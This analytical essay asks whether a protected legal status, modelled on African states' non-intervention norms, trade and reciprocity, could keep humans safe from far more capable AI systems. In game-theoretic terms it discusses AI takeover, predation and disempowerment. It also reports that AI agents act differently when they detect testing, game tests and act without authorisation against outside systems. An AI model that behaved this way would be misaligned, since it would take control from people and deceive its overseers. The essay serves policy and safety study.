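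A protected human status would be a similar right with the roles reversed. The payoffs in the original game are symmetrical, so the same calculation applies. AIs would exploit, humans would obey, and humans would get 1,500. But the AIs would have to leave humans that much only because humans could get 1,000 by fighting. If human resistance were hopeless, the AIs could leave humans almost nothing and still be obeyed. In this model, a bare right protects its holder only to the extent that the holder could otherwise resist.

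The African record counts against such a bleak conclusion, since non-intervention was also a bare right. But each African government received the same protection it gave its neighbours, so the rule was more than a concession by the strong to the weak. Salib and Goldstein's argument is much stronger for a right that only one side needs.

### Peace through repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems some of the rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue in tort for harm to themselves or their property. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine.

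An ordinary sale can also be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, the buyer and seller each get 3 from an honest exchange, but one who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. Without a court, both cheat and each gets 1. If a court can make a cheater pay compensation, each gets 2 when only one cheats and 3 when neither does, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

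A gain of 3 is trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 honest exchanges each side has earned more than 5,000. The large game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer the best response to a partner who intends to keep trading, but it is still the best response to one who is about to attack, so both war and peace are stable outcomes. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could also help here by signalling to AIs that humans intend to trade.

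The sum leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. In a note, Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A side that discounted by a tenth of a percent per exchange could trade forever and never gain enough to make peace the better choice. Peace in this model therefore requires patience as well as trade, although humans and AIs might make thousands of exchanges a day, so the discount from one to the next could be far smaller than a tenth of a percent.

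There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies compare groups of people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about partners as unequal as humans and a superintelligence.

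The proposal also only works if humans can sell something AIs would buy. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would take scarce computer chips away from the search.

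The result depends on which resource is scarce. Humans don't need chips to live, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that humans would earn enough to live on.

Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems rights makes no difference if the systems are strong enough to defeat humans while losing almost nothing, and write that "we are dead either way". They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this. But they offer no remedy for this case, which is where a protected status that humans cannot enforce matters most.

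Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argued that AI systems with lawful ways of pursuing their own goals would have less reason to rebel, and would have property to lose if the legal order collapsed. This might give them an interest in a legal system that also protected humans, though they might limit those protections to one another.

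### A superintelligence that gives humans no weight

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a harder case. He imagines a system whose only goal is to make paperclips and that assigns no value to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. He then removes human defences one at a time.

At first, humans can still punish theft, for instance by cutting off the system's electricity. The system buys the zinc if paying is better for it than stealing and being punished. The threat is credible only if carrying out the punishment harms humans less than the theft would. Otherwise they put up with the loss, and the system steals.

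Next, the system becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. It no longer has any reason to pay. But it may "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Thompson's condition for this is

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything once, T is what it gets each period by skimming, and s is what it gets each period after people have left. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values income one period later. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, for example, it will skim as long as δ is at least 0.5.

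Precolonial African rulers faced a similar limit in Herbst's account, because people they taxed too heavily could often move away. But being able to leave does not protect people when the wealth is in something they cannot take with them, such as a zinc mine. It also fails to protect them if the rival AI systems agree to divide up the humans instead of competing for them.

In Thompson's third case there is nowhere to go. The same condition applies, but s is now low because people who have lost everything produce little. A patient system therefore taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan.

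Mobutu impoverished Zaire even though he ruled it long enough to have benefited from its growth. A superintelligence that feared replacement by a newer system might be just as short-sighted, however long it could last in principle.

In the last case the system has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no interest in future production. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of how people traded with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. Humans produce only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. A system that wants more has to pay in advance and collect the zinc later. It will do so if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of trading, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to payoffs that come after a short delay. If it is less patient, it ignores the humans, and they stay poor.

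Thompson concludes that complete predation would happen only if enforcement, exit and patience all failed. His last case also assumes that people with almost nothing are not worth robbing, which would be false if the system wanted the land they live on. It further assumes that people can choose how much to produce, although a system that strong could probably force them to work. He discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would still keep its slaves healthy enough to be productive.

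He also considers a self-sufficient system that harms humans only as a by-product, much as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that humans might bribe it to do less damage, and that worse damage would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. But a stronger incentive would not by itself give humans anything to offer, and a system that needs nothing from them would be very hard to bribe.

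### AI systems as makers of law

In these models, AI systems respond to the law but do not write it. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI agents will increasingly write, interpret and enforce the rules. He also argues that they will in practice be subjects of law, because their actions can comply with it or break it, and that they will use contracts and courts to get what they want.

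AI systems have already helped to write rules. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and several versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt points out that an agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient.

That is a serious problem for any human status that exists only in law, because the systems it is meant to restrain might be the ones interpreting it. Kolt also warns that giving AI systems broad rights could backfire, as it sometimes did when corporations used their legal standing to shape the law in their favour. Even without such rights, AI systems could gradually make the law so complex that humans could no longer take part in it, an outcome he calls legal disempowerment.

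Kolt also discusses a source of restraint that does not depend on what humans can offer or threaten. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people in a well-functioning legal system do not follow rules only to avoid punishment, but also use them as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI system with this attitude would obey a ban on harming humans even when it could break the ban safely. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such a system. It is hard to distinguish real commitment from good performance on a test, and AI agents often find ways to score well without doing what the test is meant to measure.

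### Recognition, trade or fear of loss

Fear of loss protects humans in Thompson's first case, in which they can punish theft. Salib and Goldstein's argument also relies partly on this fear. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect an average of 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better under a peaceful division that gave each more than that. Humans on the verge of defeat could also destroy whatever the AIs hoped to capture.

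The remaining protection comes from trade, or more broadly from the value of what humans produce. This is the basis of Salib and Goldstein's contracts, much of Barnett's case and the other three situations in Thompson's model. In all of these, the protected party is useful or dangerous to the stronger one. This resembles Bayart's account of Mobutu, who gave Western governments good reasons to rescue him, more than Jackson's account of states that survived because others accepted their right to exist. Only an AI system with the attitude to law that Hart described would protect humans through recognition alone, and nobody knows how to make one reliably.

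These proposals could be valuable. Weak African states rarely relied on recognition alone either, and trade might keep the peace for a long time while AI systems were only moderately powerful. But the three protections Thompson lists are less independent than they appear. As AI systems became more capable, humans could lose the power to punish them at about the same time as human work lost its value. Patience in an AI system would not help humans much then, because a patient system has no reason to preserve an income it no longer needs.

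### Writing the rule in advance

Colonial powers were far stronger than the territories whose independence they accepted around 1960. Humans, by contrast, would be writing a rule while they still controlled AI systems, to protect themselves after losing that control. The systems that would later have to keep the rule would not have agreed to it, and most of them do not exist yet.

The American treaties with tribes are a closer precedent for this timing, because many tribes obtained them while still strong. But the *Lone Wolf* decision later let Congress override the Kiowas' treaty, which shows that such a promise may not last.

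Humans have one advantage that the tribes lacked. AI developers train their systems and write the documents that guide them, whereas the Kiowas had no say in how future members of Congress would be brought up. If it is possible to give AI systems a lasting commitment to a rule, humans are much better placed to do so now than later.

Acting early would also let humans see how well AI systems follow such a rule while people can still correct them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had already acted against outside parties' computer systems without authorisation. Better behaviour in future tests would give only limited reassurance because, as Kolt notes, AI agents often detect when someone is testing them and act differently.

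## Reciprocity, and whether AI systems would have reason to keep the rule

People may never be sure that training has given AI systems a lasting commitment to a rule protecting humans. They would be safer if AI systems also had selfish reasons to keep the rule. Governments often keep rules out of reciprocity, meaning that they keep a rule towards others because those others keep it in return or can punish them for breaking it. Humans too weak to punish anyone could benefit from this only indirectly, if each AI system treated them well because of how other AI systems might react.

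### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

States have no common government to enforce their agreements, yet they are not constantly at war. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986) that whatever makes states cooperate must be consistent with self-help, meaning that each state looks after itself.

In what Keohane called specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when two governments cut tariffs on each other's goods by similar amounts. In diffuse reciprocity, the partner may be a whole group and the exchange doesn't have to be equal. A government may help a neighbour without expecting anything back from it, because both belong to a group whose members generally help each other. A sense of obligation matters more here, since nobody tracks exactly who owes what.

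African governments mostly relied on diffuse reciprocity to protect their borders. Gabon did nothing in particular for Lesotho, but both benefited from a general promise based on mutual fear. Humans could not offer specific reciprocity, the direct exchange of benefits, to AI systems that needed nothing from them. To be protected by diffuse reciprocity instead, humans would have to belong to a group whose members kept the rule towards each other.

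### When the weaker side can retaliate

Game theorists usually study specific reciprocity as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two parties meet again and again, and each time either can hold back or take from the other. The condition for restraint uses four symbols:

- T is what a party gets by taking while the other holds back (it had a different meaning in Thompson's condition).
- R is what each gets when both hold back.
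- P is what each gets when both take, which amounts to open conflict.
- δ is the discount factor from Thompson's condition, which is higher for a more patient party.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose each party holds back until the other takes something, and then fights forever. A party that always holds back gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that takes gets T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

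R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, for example, δ must be at least 0.5. This example and the next are illustrations written for this report, and their numbers are not estimates.

P, the stronger side's payoff from open conflict, rises as the weaker side loses strength, because fighting then does the stronger side less damage. If P is 2, the stronger side needs a δ of about 0.67 to hold back, and if P is 2.5, it needs 0.8. If P is 4, it prefers conflict to restraint, which gives it 3. The formula then requires a δ of 2, which is impossible, so no amount of patience would make it hold back.

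Restraint can break down before the weaker side loses the power to retaliate. Suppose both sides know the date on which humans will lose that power. An AI system that takes something in the last period before then has no later retaliation to fear. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in that period either. Both sides will therefore take from each other in the last period regardless of what happened earlier, so neither can use it to reward or punish what the other did in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. In practice nobody would know the exact date, which weakens the argument because retaliation might still be possible next time.

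Joanne Gowa reviewed the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on this game in the same issue of International Organization. She objected that real states are less selfish than the players in the model and live under less complete anarchy. She also thought the model neglected what happens inside each state. Similarly, an AI system's training might affect its behaviour more than these payoffs do, but humans would then be relying on its goodwill rather than on reciprocity.

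### When others punish a breach

A party that cannot retaliate may still be safe if others retaliate for it. Suppose a strong party can take something worth g, once, from a party that cannot resist. There is a chance q that other strong parties treat this as a breach of their own rules and stop cooperating with it, which costs it ℓ in every later period. The expected cost is qℓδ in the next period, qℓδ² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to qℓδ/(1 − δ). The strong party therefore refrains if

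g ≤ qℓδ/(1 − δ)

With g at 10, ℓ at 2 and δ at 0.9, the strong party would lose 18 if it were certain to lose cooperation. It therefore has reason to refrain only if q is above about 0.56 (10/18).

This condition does not include the victim's power to retaliate, so a powerless party could in principle be quite safe. But if g were more than 18, even certain punishment would not be enough. An AI system able to take the whole planet's land and energy might gain more than other systems could make it lose.

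Among African states, q was fairly high for annexation because the victim and the governments that upheld the rule were all states. An attack on one state's borders weakened a rule that protected the others, much as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait made Saudi Arabia fear that it might be next. But q was still well below 1, since the Organisation of African Unity did not condemn Amin when he claimed to have annexed part of Tanzania. For other breaches q was much lower, and nobody punished Tanzania when it later overthrew Amin.

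The other part of the penalty, ℓ, helps explain why outcasts broke the rules more freely. Apartheid South Africa had already lost much of the cooperation that other governments could withhold. The United States also had little to lose when it seized Maduro, but in its case this was because few governments could stop dealing with it without serious harm to themselves. By the same logic, the most capable AI system might risk the least by breaking a rule.

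The condition also assumes that the others want to punish. By punishing, they would give up their own gains from dealing with the offender, and they might prefer to join in, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland. If all the AI systems joined in dispossessing humans, q would be zero.

### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think something like this is likely. They give their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

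They doubt, first, that there would be several AI systems that need common rules. One system might take control before it had any serious rivals. Several systems might merge, or build a successor that pursued a combination of their goals. In any of these cases, no independent system would be left to punish one that broke the rules.

Even if several AI systems respected one another's property, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for them to respect ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from his hen do not conclude that he is a thief, and similarly, an AI system that saw another one take things from humans need not conclude that it would steal from AI systems. In the condition above, q would then be close to zero.

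They add that AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. People often have to judge a stranger by how he treats third parties, so a person who cheats anyone can damage his reputation with everyone. AI systems that could check each other directly would need such clues much less. Humans could not join these arrangements because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

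Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They predict that humans would soon hold almost all the power there, although nobody could say exactly when or how.

The mouse city is a less convincing analogy than the hen. Mice cannot go to court or even know that they own anything, whereas humans already use the legal system that AI systems would inherit. For decades, weak African states also kept far more than they could have defended. But Chad and France were both states, and the gap between them was tiny compared with the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

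The hen comparison also does not show that q must be zero. Most people would distrust a farmer who tortured his hens, even though the hens could not complain to anyone. Whether an act damages someone's reputation depends on what observers care about, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that humans protect some animals because they care about them. So q would depend on what the other AI systems valued.

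The economist Robin Hanson was more hopeful in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to live in. People who retire abroad have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who obey the law enough to respect their property, and they don't need those neighbours to share all their values. Hanson thought humans could likewise live comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

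Hanson did not explain in the essay why robots would keep using the same law for humans and robots. A likely reason is that exceptions make a law less dependable for everyone. If AI systems could cancel human property rights whenever they liked, each would have to wonder whose rights might be cancelled next. An AI system's title to anything it had bought from a human would also be doubtful. Under these conditions q could be high.

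But American land law suggests that a legal system can make an exception of this kind quite easily. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the Supreme Court refused to recognize private purchases of land from the tribes, which made land grants from the government more secure. The discovery rule behind that decision had protected the European powers from each other but did little to protect the tribes from them. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view than their example of the hen, because the tribes, unlike a hen, could make contracts and treaties.

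The comparison with retirement has another weakness. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and retired citizens can vote. Hanson himself warned that large numbers of immigrants might vote to overturn the law under which the existing population prospered.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume considered a very similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Zagorac (2015) discusses the passage in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*.

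Hume held that humans should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could have no rights or property against their masters. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. He thought people have rules of justice because the rules are useful, and that a rule restraining the strong would be useless if the strong were never inconvenienced by breaking it. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, explains that Hume restricted true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape its rules.

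Humans who had lost all power over AI systems would be in much the same position as these creatures. Hume's "humanity" could still protect them, because it is a concern for the happiness of others that expects nothing in return. Zagorac argues that it is not reliable enough. In Hume's account, people can sympathise with any thinking being, but they act mostly for those close to them, and nobody is vicious merely for failing to help distant strangers. Hume's next paragraph supports this criticism, as he wrote there that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

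Hume's argument has a gap, though, because he treats the strong as a single group. If some of the strong punish others for mistreating the weak, whoever breaks the rule suffers inconvenience, and a rule of justice becomes useful in Hume's sense. Kuwait was too weak to make Iraq feel its resentment after the 1990 invasion, but a US-led coalition forced Iraq to withdraw.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier developed a full theory from a similar starting point. He tried to derive morality from the bargain self-interested people would make for mutual gain. His theory also requires people who want to cooperate not to exploit one another beforehand, but this protects only potential partners. In a passage that Nussbaum (2003) quotes in *Beyond the Social Contract*, Gauthier wrote that old people had already earned their care through earlier work. He thought it was a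 greater problem to care for handicapped people who needed more than they could ever produce.

A past contribution gives a selfish party no reason to help the contributor now, unless refusing would leave that party worse off later. This applies to humans too, who might claim to resemble the old people in Gauthier's example because they built the AI systems.

Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that theories like Gauthier's can include more beings than Gauthier suggested and can require decent treatment for many animals. This could happen if, for example, some bargainers care about those who cannot bargain and insist on protecting them. Cohen accepts that such a theory may give some beings higher moral standing than others, but denies that this necessarily permits oppression.

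Nussbaum thinks justice should not be based on a bargain between rough equals. She describes Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and severe mental disabilities, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. If independent and productive people design a society's basic institutions for each other, they can consider Sesha only as an afterthought. Nussbaum wants to start instead from the dignity of people as social animals with needs.

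She adds that such theories misdescribe everyone else too. People need care as children, often in old age, and sometimes when injured or ill in between. She cites a 1998 government estimate that nearly one in four American households was looking after a relative or friend over fifty.

This is a strong reply to Gauthier about what justice requires, but it gives the powerful no selfish reason to be just. Nussbaum's examples show that people often care for others who can never repay them. Much of that care comes from relatives who love the person, and the public probably supports it partly because people know they may need care themselves. AI systems might have neither motive to care for humans.

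### What restrained the rich states

Rich states also got little back from quasi-states. In 1987 Jackson described quasi-states as "independent largely by international courtesy". In *Sovereignty and Development*, Jackson (1991) observed that even firm agreements to transfer more money and technology to poor countries would depend on things those countries' governments could not guarantee to do. Non-intervention was one-sided in practice, because Chad could not have invaded France and so gave up nothing by promising not to.

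Specific reciprocity therefore cannot explain why rich states held back from conquest, but they had other reasons. Conquest would often have brought them little profit, so g was small. They also relied on the rule against annexation in their dealings with each other, and during the Cold War they competed for the friendship and votes of weak governments.

Governments also had a moral reason not to intervene. Williams describes how sovereignty, once a right of rulers, came to belong to peoples. Intervention then meant interfering in a people's attempt to shape its own future, so governments came to see it as morally wrong and not just illegal. This view resembled the liberal idea that individuals should be free to choose their own way of life.

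It is hard to tell how much the moral reason added. Britain and France gave up colonies they already ruled, so the cost of conquest cannot explain why, but keeping colonies had also become expensive. The moral reason was also not entirely dependable, since on Williams's account lenders later overrode poor governments' choices in the name of the same peoples' welfare.

### What could raise *q*

AI systems might not share even these moral ideas, so humans would have a strong interest in making a high q more likely. Several things could help:

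- The rule could cover every party that is weaker than the strongest AI system. An AI system that expected newer ones to overtake it would then have a reason to defend the rule.
- AI systems could hold property and settle disputes through the same registers and courts as humans. Cancelling human rights would then disturb more of their own arrangements.
- There could be many independent AI systems with different goals. A thousand copies of one system would probably all judge a breach in the same way, or all take part in it.
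- Breaches could be easy to detect. Other systems cannot punish a theft that they do not know about, or that looks like an ordinary sale.
- Some AI systems could manage property on behalf of humans, so that anyone who stole it would also have to deal with them.
- Some AI systems could regard the rule as binding and be willing to punish a breach even at a cost to themselves.

The first of these is closest to the mutual fear among African governments. But AI systems worried about being overtaken could agree to protect older AI systems and leave humans out, much as African governments protected each other's states but not Buganda or Biafra. Humans would be more likely to be included if AI systems adopted the rule while humans still had something to bargain with.

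If AI systems could inspect each other's minds, they could confirm that one of them really would punish others for harming humans, which would make its threat more credible. But they could also confirm that a system stole only from humans, and they would then have no selfish reason to avoid dealing with it.

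## What such a status could cost humans

AI systems could follow a rule protecting humans for centuries and still leave humans badly off, much as other states respected Zaire's borders while its people grew poorer. People in weak states often suffered because their states depended on foreign money and their rulers could neglect them. Some foreign governments later wanted to make the protection of such states conditional. Several writers expect similar problems for humans living with advanced AI, although most do not directly discuss a protected status.

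### Dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think people influence the economy, culture and government partly through voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed human work and cooperation. AI could remove that need.

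In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people earn money at work and spend it. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would gradually turn to customers who still had money, possibly including AI systems. A company that insisted on human managers would fall behind its competitors.

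Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This gives them a reason to build schools, and because they rely on human soldiers, those soldiers can refuse to shoot at protesters. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would have less to fear from its citizens and less to gain from educating them.

Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without any human believers.

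Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people rely on the state just when it stopped relying on them.

They think humans might still be rich in this future but control a shrinking share of the economy, which they call relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

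Matthew Barnett disagreed in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. When Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better, Barnett answered that they could offer land, businesses and investments, and live on these as retired people do. He added that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law still protects most people.

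One objection is that AI systems might invest better than humans. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, AI systems earn 10 percent, and both reinvest everything. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 99 years and more than 99 percent after 200. Human wealth would have grown about 17,000-fold by then, so people could buy far more of anything AI systems could produce cheaply. But if the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, humans could afford less of it each year.

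In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett accepts that humans may end up with a very small share of wealth and power. He compares them to European aristocrats, many of whom grew richer during the Industrial Revolution while their class lost its dominance. He also thinks sophisticated AI systems might deserve a share of the future for their own sake. The comparison is less comforting for anyone who wants humans to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that uses the aristocrats to show that owning capital does not preserve power.

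Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the human share would fall. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that humans will own all the capital by default, and he sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own any. If AI systems did earn wages, their owners could keep copying them until those wages barely covered the cost of running them.

This is a good reply to the calculation above, but it conflicts with proposals to let AI systems own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a possible compromise, in which AI systems run corporations that humans own. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and leaves other kinds of disempowerment to political remedies. Those remedies would work only if governments still had some reason to listen to voters.

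Dependence might at least be much more comfortable for humans than it was for aid recipients. Giving eight billion people $50,000 a year each would cost $400 trillion, which is several times the world's present output but less than half a percent of an economy a thousand times larger. But support can be unreliable even when it costs the giver little, as Britain's recent aid cuts showed.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways of sharing the gains from AI, up to the point where AI carries out all essential production, research and decision-making. Humans would then need AI systems to keep paying them as well as leave them alone, and a rule modelled on non-intervention would not secure the payments.

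### Capture by human rulers

Davidson thinks the economic changes would probably leave a few people in control. Heads of government and owners of AI companies could ask honest AI advisers what was happening, and they are few enough to coordinate. He thinks every human could lose power even after developers have learned to make AI systems do what people intend, but guesses this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

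*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains why everyone else might then do badly. It starts with countries that live on oil or minerals, where the government can neglect its people because it does not depend on their taxes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, and they expect the effect to last longer because AI does not run out.

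Resource-rich countries have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

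Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that autocrats such as Oman's shared oil money because they feared revolt. This makes the comparison more worrying for humans, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear. Norway is a more hopeful case. It had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

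A small group might also use AI to take power illegally. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar pointed out in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems could replace these people and might obey a single leader. Developers or officials might also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. Unlike Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone, a ruler with loyal AI soldiers could have a strong army without fearing a coup.

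A protected human status could make it more rewarding to seize the office that speaks for a population. If AI systems may not govern or dispossess humans without consent, whoever can give that consent can sell it for a lot. AI systems seeking land or energy would need someone to sign the contracts, and they might accept whoever held office, as foreign companies did with Mobutu. A president could lease out a whole region, keep the payments and ask AI systems for protection against the people who lived there. None of this would break the rule if the president's consent counted as theirs.

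But AI systems would not have to deal with humans through governments. States dealt with Zaireans through their government partly because foreign officials could not ask millions of people what they wanted. AI systems probably could, and they could pay each person directly. They could also protect people from their own rulers, whereas the rule of non-intervention generally kept other states from protecting Ugandans from Amin.

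### Conditions that AI systems might set

AI systems that protected people from their rulers would have to decide which rulers had gone too far. European governments made similar judgments when they decided which countries were civilised. AI systems could also impose conditions without breaking the rule, by withholding goods humans depended on, much as lenders did.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions run by AI might come to treat human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson replies that this would be reasonable, and compares it to how most people would view a ten-year-old making big decisions. He thinks humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to AI systems that shared our aims could be a grave mistake.

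Barnett makes a related point about children, whom society protects from harm but denies certain freedoms because it considers them immature. He worries about people treating AI systems this way. But he also expects AI systems to plan more wisely than humans before long, and they could then apply the same reasoning to humans. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill extended this reasoning from children to whole peoples. He excluded societies he considered backward from his principle of liberty, and thought despotism over them was legitimate if it aimed to improve them.

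If the test compared how well humans govern with how well far more capable AI systems could, humans might never pass it, whereas children grow up and Japan could adopt new legal codes. Such a test would give AI systems a permanent reason to take over. Humans could meet a fixed test, such as a ban on mass killing.

The comparison with colonial rule is weakest if developers have trained AI systems to care about human welfare. European governments often gained land or trade by judging other countries uncivilised, whereas such AI systems might gain nothing from judging humans incapable. But a protector that cares about people's welfare may overrule them more often, because it has a reason to correct any choice that harms them, including their laws and diets. AI systems would also need to value people's freedom to make their own mistakes, which Jackson considered part of independence.

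### Making the status less costly

Who holds the rights probably matters most. If each person held them, no president could sell everyone's consent at once. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a proposal for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake in companies. People should probably receive income from such a stake without being able to sell it, to avoid losses like those that followed allotment on American Indian reservations. Humans would still need some shared body to decide on the climate or common land, but the rule could limit what that body could sign away.

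Funding such stakes could be difficult. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an automated British economy and finds that most of the lasting profit takes the form of AI licence fees, which foreign owners can take out of the country. Companies deduct these fees from taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing from them, and a tax on robots doesn't reach them either. A levy on AI revenue would work better. *Position* proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

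Humans would also be less dependent if they kept some ability to manage without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies save money by replacing junior staff with AI but then have nobody to become experts later. A society could pay some people to keep learning medicine, farming, engineering and law, much as it pays for an army it hopes not to use. This would be expensive, and competition would discourage it. But it would directly affect whether disempowerment is permanent, which according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back.

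Keeping human experts would not be enough if they simply adopted an AI system's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work no longer reflected their human members' values.

Any conditions on protection should come with a right of appeal to someone who gains nothing from the decision. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system representing their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI delegates. Such delegates could make it much easier to challenge a ruling that no human fully understands. But people could not easily check whether a delegate was loyal, and appealing would mean little if copies of the system that made the ruling heard the appeal.

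A right to leave might be more dependable because people can use it without having to persuade anyone. It would help people living under a bad human ruler or a domineering AI system, provided they could take their income with them and had somewhere to go. Ideally, their options would include places that humans still ran themselves, though perhaps less well than AI systems would.
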